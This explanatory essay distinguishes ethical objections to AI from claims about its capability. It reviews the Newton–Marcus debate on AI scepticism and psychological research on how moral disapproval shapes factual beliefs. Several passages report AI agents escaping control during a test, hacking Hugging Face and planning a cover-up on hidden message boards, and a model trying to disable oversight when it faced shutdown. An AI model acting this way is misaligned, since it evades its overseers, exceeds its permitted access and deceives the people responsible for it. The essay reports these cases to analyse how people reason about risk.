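# Sceptical dismissal of AI risk, and how ethical objections differ from capability objections

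## Judging whether AI should exist and judging what it can do

Sceptical dismissal of AI risk is the rejection of warnings about artificial intelligence on the ground that the technology does not work, or that the warnings are a kind of advertising for it. The position spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many sceptics also think AI is wrong because companies built it out of other people's work without asking, it makes jobs worse, and it fills the internet with rubbish. Their opponents say these ethical objections have come to decide the sceptics' view of what AI can do, so that someone who hates AI will call it useless whatever it does. The sceptics reply that this accusation is a convenient way to ignore them.

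Critics of AI often make several claims at once, so judging who is right requires knowing which claim is at issue. The title of Killjoy (2026), *AI Doesn't Work and We All Know it Doesn't Work*, is a claim about performance, while the subtitle, "or: why I don't like AI", expresses a dislike that could have many grounds. The essay opens with a graduation ceremony where students crossed the stage without hearing their names because the college had an AI read them. Anyone could test the performance claim in that case by counting the AI's mistakes against a list of graduates. Killjoy adds that nobody would hire a structural engineer who "gets it right about 70% of the time". Killjoy's main reason for disliking AI is that society is rebuilding itself around a tool that doesn't work. This moral complaint depends on a factual premise, so it weakens if the tool improves, though other complaints may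 remain.

*The case against generative AI* (Lyman, 2026) mixes ethical and capability objections in another way, by including both in a list of more than fifty "harms caused by generative AI". One entry is that AI "is built on stolen labor", which would be an injury to somebody even if the models were superb. Another is that claims about its abilities "are highly exaggerated", which is an objection to how good the models are. A reader interested in the injuries may well accept this capability claim along with them.

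### What a claim about risk contains

An *ethical objection*, in the strict sense, is a claim that building or using AI is wrong, whatever it can do. Lyman's entry about stolen labour is an example. A *capability claim* is about what an AI system is able to do, and a *propensity claim* is about what it tends to do when nobody has told it to. A locksmith, for example, is able to open a stranger's front door but may have no tendency to do so. A *risk claim* is a claim that some harm is likely enough to matter. It depends on a capability, on exposure (something valuable within reach), and on either a propensity in the system or a person who wants to misuse it.

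*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in late July 2026. Some of the company's AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions rather than only answering in text, had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another technology company. A month later, independent researchers reported that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had planned the break-in, and then a cover-up, on secret message boards they had built for themselves.

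The capability was breaking into a working company's systems and coordinating in large numbers. The propensity was doing this without being told to. The exposure was a connection between the test and other people's computers. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, made a much larger claim about risk, saying the episode felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That claim needs further premises, chiefly that later agents will be more capable and better at hiding. Someone could accept every fact about the Hugging Face episode and still think Cotra extrapolates too far. But none of the premises concerns whether anyone should have built the agents, and a person who thinks OpenAI should close has no more reason than anyone else to doubt that the break-in happened.

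Moral judgments about AI often depend on beliefs about what it can do, and properly so. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused that company and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". This moral charge rests on a claim about risk, since there would be no gamble if the systems were feeble. A person can therefore judge AI to be wrong because of a strictly ethical objection or because they believe it is dangerous, and only the second kind of judgment should change with the evidence about capability.

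### Four positions, each with a holder

Coxon thinks that developing AI is wrong and that AI is powerful. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna also think developing it is wrong, but they think AI is weak. Kagan-Kans (2026), in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes their book *The AI Con*, where they call AI "a con" and tell readers that it will not replace their jobs, only make them worse. Kagan-Kans also interviewed Dean Ball, until recently an AI policy writer at the White House, who thinks AI is both acceptable and powerful. Ball sees no strong risk to civilisation and wants governments to use AI to deliver far better public services.

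The remaining sceptics like the field but think little of its best-known product, the large language models behind chatbots. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has spent his career building neural networks, is one of them. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (Riley, 2024) records his remark that large language models "suck" and his belief that breakthroughs elsewhere in AI might still produce general intelligence.

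| | AI is powerful | AI is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong** | Coxon | Bender and Hanna |
| **AI is acceptable** | Ball | LeCun (on language models) |

People hold all four combinations of answers in the grid, so neither answer determines the other. The answers may still cluster in practice, but surveys would have to show that. "Powerful" can refer to AI's effects on society or to what the systems can do. Riley places Bender among scholars who "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake", because they regard the companies behind it as dangerous, which is power in the first sense. The grid concerns what the systems can do, and Bender's estimate of that is low.

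### Turing, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

People were confusing the two questions when AI barely existed. Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation, and then considered nine objections. The second, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot. Turing thought this objection called for consolation more than refutation, and he suspected that intellectuals felt it most strongly because they value thinking most highly. This objector is frightened rather than morally outraged, but makes the same mistake of turning a wish about the world into a belief about it.

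The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a capability claim. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that programs made of explicit rules would stall because human intelligence draws on a body and on background know-how that nobody can write out as rules. People could and did test claims of this sort. Dreyfus had been scathing about computer chess in 1965, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him at it. His case against hand-written rules has held up better than the claim in his title, since the systems that now hold conversations learn from examples.

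Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is the classic statement of the moral case for keeping some tasks from computers. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. He argued in the book that people ought not to hand a computer tasks such as judging a defendant or treating a patient's mind, even if it could perform them. This objection is strictly ethical because it doesn't depend on what computers can do. He also argued that nobody should give computers work that demands wisdom, because nobody knew how to make them wise. This second argument rests on a claim about capability, and would fail if somebody found out how to do so.

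### "Fake and sucks" against "real and dangerous"

The technology journalist Casey Newton started the current quarrel in December 2024, after a conference in Berkeley, with *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Newton, 2024), published in Platformer. He sorted AI's critics into two camps. Outsiders, who write about AI in newsletters and on social networks, think that it "is fake and sucks". Insiders, who build or study it, think that it is "real and dangerous", and Newton agreed with them. As evidence that AI is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and listed uses such as halving scam losses for an Australian bank's customers and restoring a patient's lost voice.

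He had two kinds of evidence that AI was "dangerous". The first concerned misuse. Amazon's chief security officer had seen hostile attempts on its systems rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, though the figure alone does not show how many attempts needed AI. The second concerned the model's own propensities. OpenAI had found that its o1 model tried to disable oversight in 5% of cases when it was led to believe that it was being watched and faced shutdown. This suggests a modest propensity, observed in a contrived setting.

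Newton complained that the first camp focuses on what AI does badly while engineers keep improving the best it can do. His main example was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had published prompts that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Marcus told him that developers train new models on the published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

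The replies came within days. Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called the two camps a false dichotomy, since a stupid AI can still produce propaganda or pick targets for a weapon. He expected general intelligence to arrive, but not soon and not from language models alone. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns, but not "the entire species", and that even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start on a global treaty now. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, thought generative AI was dangerous because it does not work as its makers advertise. He compared it to ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector that police departments bought for millions. It never became accurate enough to rely on, and the police harassed people because of its errors.

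Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, called the whole framework "at best useless", because asking whether AI is real leaves out who pays for it and whom it hurts. Riley categorised the sceptics, which Newton had not done. He described eight groups, including cognitive scientists, teachers and critics of AI art, and put Marcus in a ninth category of his own. He then considered whether each group thinks AI is fake or sucks. His answer was no for seven groups and "kind of" for the "neo-Luddite wing", which includes the journalist Ed Zitron.

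The critics were right about the classification. Each of Newton's labels ties a judgment of AI's ability to a judgment of its worth, and most of the people he was describing had tied them differently or not at all. Newton was more accurate about the direction of the technology. Marcus's claim in the same reply that none of GPT-3's broad weaknesses, including mathematical reasoning, had been "remotely robustly solved" has not held up.

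### The charge against the left

By 2025 the accusation had a harsher name, "AI denialism". Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* described three forms of it: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" stringing words together by probability, and that it will not change the economy much. His first example was the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said in the same essay that she had never used ChatGPT. The label fits the third form badly, because Mounk himself concedes that the promised productivity gains had so far not appeared, and economists who forecast small effects because they have seen only small effects are at least using the data.

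Kagan-Kans then made the charge political in early 2026. He quoted four left-leaning American magazines, all of them explaining that chatbots merely predict or rearrange words, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, for whom AI is a "spicy autocomplete machine". He likened this to an old move in arguments about climate. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds far too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs infrared radiation. "It only predicts the next word" is deflating in the same way, and a description of how something works says little by itself about how much it can do. He also noticed a strain in the sceptics' account of work, where employers are replacing people with a thing that cannot do the job. (The strain is real but there is no contradiction. Employers do buy bad substitutes, as ShotSpotter's customers found.)

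Quotations show that a view is current in certain magazines, but not how many people on the left share it, and Kagan-Kans himself lists exceptions, starting with Senator Bernie Sanders. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) disputed the charge altogether. He pointed to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic, successful campaigns against data centres, state laws, and public support for the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over AI. This evidence concerns whether the left is persuading people and winning fights, whereas Kagan-Kans's complaint was about whether its intellectuals have an accurate picture of the technology. A movement can win fights over a technology it misunderstands, which may be why Bracy, writing as someone on the left in *The Critics are Right*, could find Merchant's rebuttal persuasive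 and still come down mostly on the other side.

### When a dismissal is reflexive

"Denialism" implies more than error. The useful core of the idea is *reflexive dismissal*, which means rejecting a risk claim regardless of whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. Suppose a columnist rejects nine in ten warnings that rest on strong evidence and nine in ten that rest on weak evidence. A reader then learns nothing about the next warning from the columnist's rejection of it.

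Being wrong is a different fault from dismissing something by reflex. Careful people can be wrong when the evidence is misleading or incomplete. Marcus misjudged how far the models would improve, but he gave reasons that could be tested against later models. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he volunteers that computers mastered Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading pronouns, sooner than he had forecast. Reflexive dismissal can also turn out to be right. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, recalls Newton saying that he deeply regretted having tried to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency. Someone who dismissed everything Silicon Valley was selling would have judged crypto well and language models badly.

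The fact that a critic has never used the product doesn't settle the matter either. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, the legal technologist Richard Susskind uses the term "irrational rejectionism" for dismissing AI systems without bothering to see them at work. Such a dismissal is a fair reason for suspicion. But Tolentino could have learned a good deal about ChatGPT from people who use it, and what matters is whether anything she learned could have changed her mind.

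Bender has written that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", and Kagan-Kans correctly observes that no improvement in the models could count against this. That is not a flaw in a thesis about what meaning is. But other people are wrong to use the thesis to dismiss claims about what AI can do, because whether 1,200 agents can break into a company's servers does not depend on whether they understand the word "server".

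*The Nation* was one of the four magazines Kagan-Kans quoted, for a passage comparing what AI knows to what a calculator knows. In September 2026 it published Futrelle's article on the agents, with a headline to the effect that AI risk deniers had run out of time. A magazine has many writers, so this doesn't mean anyone changed their mind. But if that whole milieu had dismissed AI risk purely by reflex, the magazine would not have published the article.

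## How moral disapproval changes beliefs about facts

Whether a company stole its training data has little bearing on whether its model can read an X-ray. Yet people tend to adjust their factual beliefs to match their moral ones. Psychologists have studied how this happens with subjects such as condoms and nuclear power, but seldom with AI.

In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto divide the process into three parts. *Moralisation* turns a preference into a matter of right and wrong. "Factualization" is their word for constructing factual-looking justifications for a moral judgment, and "socialization" is when other people reinforce the resulting beliefs.

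Moral disapproval of AI can lead people to doubt evidence that it works. Suppose an illustrator finds AI pictures ugly, then learns that the company behind them trained its model on her portfolio without asking. Her distaste becomes a moral objection. She then hears that a similar model finds tumours that doctors miss, which would mean that something she condemns also saves lives. She could live with that discomfort or soften her objection, but doubting the claim is easier. She only has to hold the study to a higher standard than one she liked, perhaps by pointing out that a company paid for it. She isn't lying, and the funding is a fair thing to question. But her friends, who have their own grievances against AI, repeat her doubts to each other, and eventually everyone she knows has heard from someone else that "AI doesn't work".

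The psychologist Peter Ditto, whom Murdock interviewed for the University of California, illustrates this uneven standard of proof with a 1979 experiment at Stanford. The researchers showed people a study of whether capital punishment deters crime, and varied only its conclusion. People thought better of the study when they agreed with its conclusion.

### Wrong even if it works

In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) tested the link between moral judgments and factual beliefs. They began with imaginary cases like the trolley problem, where killing one person would save several others. The more immoral people thought the killing was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to do any good.

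Their second study concerned real policies. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, 1,567 visitors to a psychology website answered questions about capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. They rated each practice from one to seven on how wrong it was, and on whether it would still be wrong if it achieved its aims. Then they estimated its costs and benefits. People who thought a practice was wrong even if it worked tended to believe it did not work and did more harm. For example, those who thought promoting condoms was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy tended to think condoms were bad at preventing pregnancy.

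The "even if" rating is close to a purely ethical objection, which should be compatible with any belief about effectiveness. In practice, respondents' factual beliefs tended to align with their principles. This tendency was strongest among people with firm moral convictions who considered themselves well informed.

A correlation like this doesn't show which belief came first. Somebody might learn that executions don't deter murder and then decide that they are wrong. The "even if" wording only partly rules this out, because people find it hard to set aside what they believe. Liu and Ditto therefore ran a third study, in which people read essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently right or inherently wrong. The essays changed readers' beliefs about its costs and benefits, even though they contained no information about its consequences. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron,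 Becker and Huck (2022) also found that moral values influence factual beliefs, using a preregistered online experiment with 1,500 Americans. The influence depended on people's existing politics.

There is decent evidence that people who think something is wrong can come to believe that it does not work. It is harder to explain why they would believe that it is not dangerous, because Liu and Ditto's participants believed that the practices they condemned had more harmful effects.

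### The affect heuristic

Risk and benefit tend to rise together across technologies, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless, yet people judge the technologies they see as riskier to be less beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgments from a general good or bad feeling about the technology (the "affect") instead of working out the risks and benefits separately.

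If people judge both risks and benefits by how they feel about something, they should rely on that feeling more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had as long as they liked. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students, where −1 means a perfect inverse relationship and 0 means none. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and roughly zero without it.

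The second experiment, with a little over 200 students in Oregon, tested whether changing beliefs about a technology's risk would also change beliefs about its benefit, and vice versa. Each student read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Depending on the group, the texts described only the risk or only the benefit, as either high or low. A paragraph about the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it gave no information about benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the correlation between the changes in risk and benefit ratings was −0.75.

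That figure makes the effect look more consistent than it was. The texts changed the rating they targeted in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They found the same inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, except that telling people a technology had little benefit did not make them think it riskier. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed in the original experiment. Efendić and colleagues suggest that feelings may respond more to risk than to a lack of benefit, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very risky. They also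 note that neither experiment shows that a feeling connects the two judgments.

### Getting from dislike to "not dangerous"

If the affect heuristic applied straightforwardly to AI, people who dislike AI would think it both useless and dangerous, as many do. But the sceptics who dismiss warnings about AI agents escaping human control think it useless and, in that respect, harmless. The exception that Efendić and colleagues found helps explain this a little, because it suggests that hearing "AI is useless" need not make anyone more afraid of it, but it doesn't explain why someone would become less afraid.

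For moral disapproval of AI to make someone think a danger less likely, they must also believe that the danger requires ability. A system can escape from its makers only if it is good at planning, hacking and deceiving people. Someone whose dislike has lowered their estimate of AI's abilities will therefore think an escape less likely, even if the same dislike has lowered their opinion of how AI would behave.

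Disliking AI leads people to dismiss its risks when it lowers their estimate of AI's ability by a larger factor than it raises their estimate of its malice or recklessness. Suppose a neutral person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become able to escape human control, and a 20% chance that it would escape if it were able. They would put the risk at 10%. Someone who loathes AI might think there is a 40% chance that it would escape if it were able, but only a 5% chance that it will become able. They would put the risk at 2%.

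People who detest nuclear weapons don't generally conclude that the weapons don't work. Dislike probably affects judgments of AI differently because saying that a system can outwit its makers sounds like praise, whereas saying that a bomb could destroy a city does not. Philosophers call "intelligent" a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and approves. A person who wants to withhold the approval may end up rejecting the description too. They may also privately believe that AI is capable but avoid saying so because it would sound like taking the companies' side. It is hard to tell from a newspaper column which of these explanations applies.

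If this account is right, people who dislike AI would readily believe warnings about harms that don't require much ability, such as wrong medical advice, polluted search results or the theft of artists' work, and resist claims about hacking and takeover. Lyman's list of harms and Karpf's comparison of AI to an unreliable gunshot detector both fit this pattern. But neither shows that dislike came first, because someone with no dislike of AI who concluded from the evidence that it was weak would accept and reject the same claims.

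### Solution aversion

People can also conclude that AI is not dangerous for reasons unrelated to its abilities. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) argued that people deny a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes their test of this with climate change. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, along with a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise by at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for example through green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

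Left-leaning people did something similar on crime. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent burglaries if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The experiments were small, with between 120 and 188 participants each, so the 22% and the 55% probably each describe a few dozen Republicans, and the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

Whether solution aversion leads someone to dismiss AI risk depends on the remedy they have in mind. Someone who wants to close the AI companies should find it easy to believe in a danger whose remedy is closing them. Solution aversion would lead them to dismiss the danger only if they expected a remedy they hated, such as more money and authority for companies that promise to build AI safely. Solution aversion applies more directly to an investor who hears that the remedy is a halt to development.

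### Do people think an immoral machine is a stupid one?

The experiments described so far concern subjects other than AI. Myers and Everett studied AI itself in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), which reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people. They mainly wanted to know whether ordinary people reject the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a more intelligent machine isn't necessarily kinder.

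In one study, 695 British participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. The description said that experts had rated the agent very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Participants expected the more intelligent agents to be more moral. Later studies defined intelligence narrowly, as skill in achieving whatever goals one has, and separated knowing what is right from wanting to do it. Participants still expected a more intelligent AI to be more concerned with avoiding harm and helping others.

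This inference runs from ability to goodness. A critic who thinks AI is weak because it is morally wrong would be making the reverse inference, and an effect in one direction doesn't guarantee one in the other. Two of the nine studies tested both directions. In the study of Tom and OmegaAI, participants rated agents with high morality as more intelligent than those with low morality, and the difference was larger for Tom. In the other study, about half of the 739 participants read that a scientific breakthrough had suddenly improved an agent's morality. They raised their estimates of its intelligence, but here the effect was larger for the AI.

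The definition of morality that participants read may have produced part of this result. It included the "ability to make morally good decisions" and "knowing to do the right thing". An agent without morality in this sense lacks a kind of knowledge, so participants could reasonably think it somewhat less intelligent.

The same studies also measured perceived danger, and the results go against the sceptic's inference. Participants thought an AI with low morality was more dangerous, even though they also thought it less intelligent. Making the AI more intelligent had no effect on its perceived danger in several studies, reduced it slightly in one, and increased it in others, including the last, which asked directly what a leap in intelligence would change. The general public, at least, therefore has no settled belief that danger requires ability, which is the extra belief that leads from dislike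 to dismissal. That belief may be more common among people who write about AI for a living, but these studies recruited ordinary members of an online panel.

Another gap is that OmegaAI was moral or immoral in how it behaved, while the usual complaints against real systems concern how companies made them. A chatbot trained on pirated books can still be polite. The closest evidence is a 2018 study by Stellar and Willer, cited by Myers and Everett, which found that people judge someone who has acted immorally to be less competent, even while agreeing that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. People who see AI executives as thieves may similarly see them as bad engineers and expect bad products from them.

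None of these experiments varies the ethics of how an AI system was made and then measures beliefs about what it can do. A simple experiment could do this by showing everyone the same system doing the same tasks. Half the participants would read that its makers had paid for the training data, and half that they had taken it without asking. Participants would rate how capable the system was, how likely it was to give harmful advice, and how likely a successor was to escape human control. If the second group gave lower ratings for capability and escape but not for harmful advice, that would be good evidence that moral disapproval leads people to dismiss AI's capabilities and risks. For now, the claim that disapproval lowers people's estimates of AI's abilities rests on analogy with the experiments on capital punishment, condoms and OmegaAI.

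### Incentives among critics and enthusiasts

People can want a factual claim to be false for reasons other than moral feeling. In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students, argue that AI threatens the income and standing of writers, artists and academics, who have responded by accepting weak arguments against it. They add that other writers gain attention by supplying these arguments, and that people whose jobs are safe join in because condemning AI has become a way to show moral seriousness.

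Kumar and colleagues' clearest example is the environmental argument against AI. By their figures, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year. They take the timing of the concern as a sign of motivated reasoning, since data centres existed for decades before AI's critics began to worry about them. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because concern would also have risen if people were responding to the industry's growth, and they themselves call the argument from future growth "worth taking seriously". They also don't compare threatened professions with safe ones, which would be the obvious test for motivated reasoning. They add that exposing a motive doesn't refute an argument, and that a threatened professional may also know the most about the work.

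Workers threatened by AI also have an incentive to doubt its abilities, as well as to criticise it. People who fear for their jobs usually suspect that AI can do them, or that employers will at least think it can, so it is comforting to believe that it can't. Ethics Unwrapped describes what Richard Susskind calls "Not Us Thinking", in which professionals agree that AI will replace other white-collar workers but consider their own field an exception. This bias leads directly to low estimates of AI's ability and requires no moral objection to AI.

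Enthusiasts have incentives too. Kumar and colleagues suggest that executives such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who predict superhuman AI within years, are probably sincere and have "drunk their own Kool-Aid". Hope can have the same effect as profit. Ethics Unwrapped quotes Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, answering a call in 2018 for slower research by saying that he was "in a rush" because people were dying in cars and hospitals. For someone who feels that way, doubting the technology means doubting that those lives can be saved, so Liu and Ditto's findings should apply to enthusiasts as much as to opponents. The affect heuristic applies to enthusiasts more simply. People who like a thing judge its benefits high and its risks low, so an enthusiast can dismiss AI risk without any extra belief about danger and ability.

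Financial interests may bias beliefs less than either side supposes. Barron and colleagues found that participants' moral values shifted their beliefs, but financial incentives to distort those beliefs did not. A payment in an online experiment is very different from a career or a shareholding, so the result doesn't rule out financial bias among the executives or the illustrators. It does suggest that who gets paid is a crude guide to who is biased.

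People can also overestimate AI without liking it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let participants take either two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. Leaving the dollar made sense only to someone who treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. In the first of four studies (1,305 participants across all four), 41% left the dollar, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled Box B. In the second, between 42% and 45% left it with the AI, compared with 15% with a random device.

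The AI was a sham, and participants had no information about its accuracy, but in the second study they guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. In a later study, 31% still left the dollar after five rounds in which the AI had always predicted that people would take both boxes. Whether people liked or disliked AI was not associated with their choice, but those who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar. In everyday scenarios with the same structure, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than the AI's.

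## How much opposition to AI is moral conviction

Moral disapproval can distort many people's beliefs about AI only if it is widespread, and many objections to AI are practical instead. Someone who avoids AI because it makes mistakes should become more willing to use it as it improves, but someone who thinks using it is wrong may never change their mind. Psychologists call this second kind of attitude a moral conviction. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) summarises research finding that people experience moral convictions as matters of objective right and wrong that apply well beyond their own preferences. People with these convictions also tend to be less tolerant of opposing views and harder for a majority to sway.

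Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how much opposition to AI is moral conviction. They began with 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common for AI as for vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, though AI ranked above both. Moral language about AI surged after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT. But headlines are a poor guide to what people think. A headline about novelists accusing an AI company of theft contains a moral word even if the journalist and every reader side with the company.

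### The survey questions

The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. One of the team, Yoel Inbar, had already studied moral opposition to GM food with a type of question that Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca devised in the 1990s. Respondents can say that they do not oppose a practice, or they can agree with statements that rule it out altogether. For AI-generated art, the questions would run roughly like this:

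- *Consequence insensitivity*: should AI art be banned, however large its benefits and however small its risks?
- *Quantity insensitivity*: is allowing some AI art just as wrong as allowing twice as much?
- *Universalism*: would AI art be wrong even in a country where everybody thought it was fine?

Someone who objects to AI pictures because they are flooding the internet should answer no to the question about quantity, because half as many would be less of a nuisance. But a person who thinks AI art is degrading in itself could answer yes to all three questions.

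Between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed AI outright, depending on the use, and most of them gave the absolute answers. If that majority holds for every use, absolute opponents make up at least 3% of Americans for the least opposed use and between 22% and 44% for the most opposed. Michael Inzlicht, the senior member of the team, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, that the moralisers are a minority, however loud.

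The proportion also depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses. Most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of the fourth use, apparently chatbots. Objections to the most familiar kind of AI may therefore be more practical than objections to the other three uses.

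### What people mean by "no matter what"

Opposition to GM food is wider and more absolute than opposition to AI. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of Americans opposed it. Of those opponents, 71%, or 45% of the whole sample, wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, reported that even more opponents in Europe held this absolute view, with 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France.

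Scott and colleagues found that absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other people, and more disgusted by the thought of eating GM food. This suggested that their opposition came from a gut feeling and had little to do with harm. Gray and Schein (2016) disagreed. In *No Absolutism Here*, they reanalysed the data and found that the absolutists' moral judgments depended heavily on how harmful they thought GM food was. Perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation as disgust did. Gray and Schein called the finding "empty absolutism", because people were only saying what they would think in a hypothetical case.

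Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, also doubted the role of disgust. In their study, the best predictor of absolute opposition was a kind of fear, a tendency to feel creeped out by things that are strange or slightly off. In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, Royzman and colleagues offered the plainer explanation that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of little value. Inbar, Scott and Rozin stood by their interpretation and replied to Gray and Schein in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*.

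The critics are right that agreeing with a sentence in a survey is weak evidence of an unconditional view. Respondents have to imagine great benefits and minor risks, and someone who is sure that GM food is poisonous may not manage it. Baron himself reported in 2000, with Sarah Leshner, that some people gave up such absolute positions after trying to think of exceptions. But the correlation with perceived harm doesn't show that absolutists would change their minds if the harm disappeared. Liu and Ditto's essays on capital punishment changed readers' moral views, and this changed their beliefs about its consequences. The same process would produce the correlation Gray and Schein found.

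People who give an absolute answer can still be open to argument. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, Inbar and colleagues reported that opponents of GM food responded to arguments that addressed their moral objections. Facts can also matter if they bear on what the person thinks is wrong. A researcher who studies the psychology of art wrote in Scientific American in March 2026 that the more people learn about the datasets and training behind AI art, the less comfortable they are with its ethics.

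That result suggests a weakness in the questions about AI. An illustrator might want AI art banned however great its benefits, because companies trained their models on her work without asking, but drop her objection once they paid her. She would count as insensitive to consequences, even though her view depends on something the companies could change. It also isn't odd for her to disregard the benefits, since most people don't think a burglary becomes acceptable if the burglar puts the money to good use.

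### One attitude or many judgments

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that people's attitudes to different uses of AI were correlated. Someone who condemned AI art, for example, was more likely than other people to condemn legal AI. A statistical model that explained these correlations by one hidden variable, called a latent factor, fit better than models with several. The researchers took this to mean that opponents have a general moral feeling about AI and don't weigh up the risks and benefits of each use. In Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht says that "pragmatic worry cannot explain" why people resist very different uses of a tool that works.

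Practical worries could explain much of the opposition to AI. People who believe that AI makes things up have a practical reason to keep it out of courtrooms, hospitals and schools, and those who distrust technology companies have one to avoid all their products. Either belief would make attitudes to different uses of AI rise and fall together, even without moral feeling. The single factor behind these attitudes is good evidence that people judge AI partly as a whole, but it doesn't identify the feeling or belief behind that judgment.

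The early version of the research also cited the single factor as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalisations. Answers given in one sitting can't show which attitude came first, and the researchers left this claim out of their later summary.

People also distinguish sharply between uses of AI. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans to rate the acceptability of 100 uses on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Participants also ticked whether each use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it benefited someone, and whether it reduced accountability. These five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses.

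This can be compatible with a single general attitude, because the two studies measured different things. When two teachers mark the same essays, the stricter one gives lower marks, but both may rank the same essay first. Similarly, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that some people are stricter than others about AI across the board, while Eriksson and colleagues found that people broadly agree on which uses are worse. Each participant rated only 12 uses, so the average for each use comes from about 70 people and doesn't show how far they disagreed.

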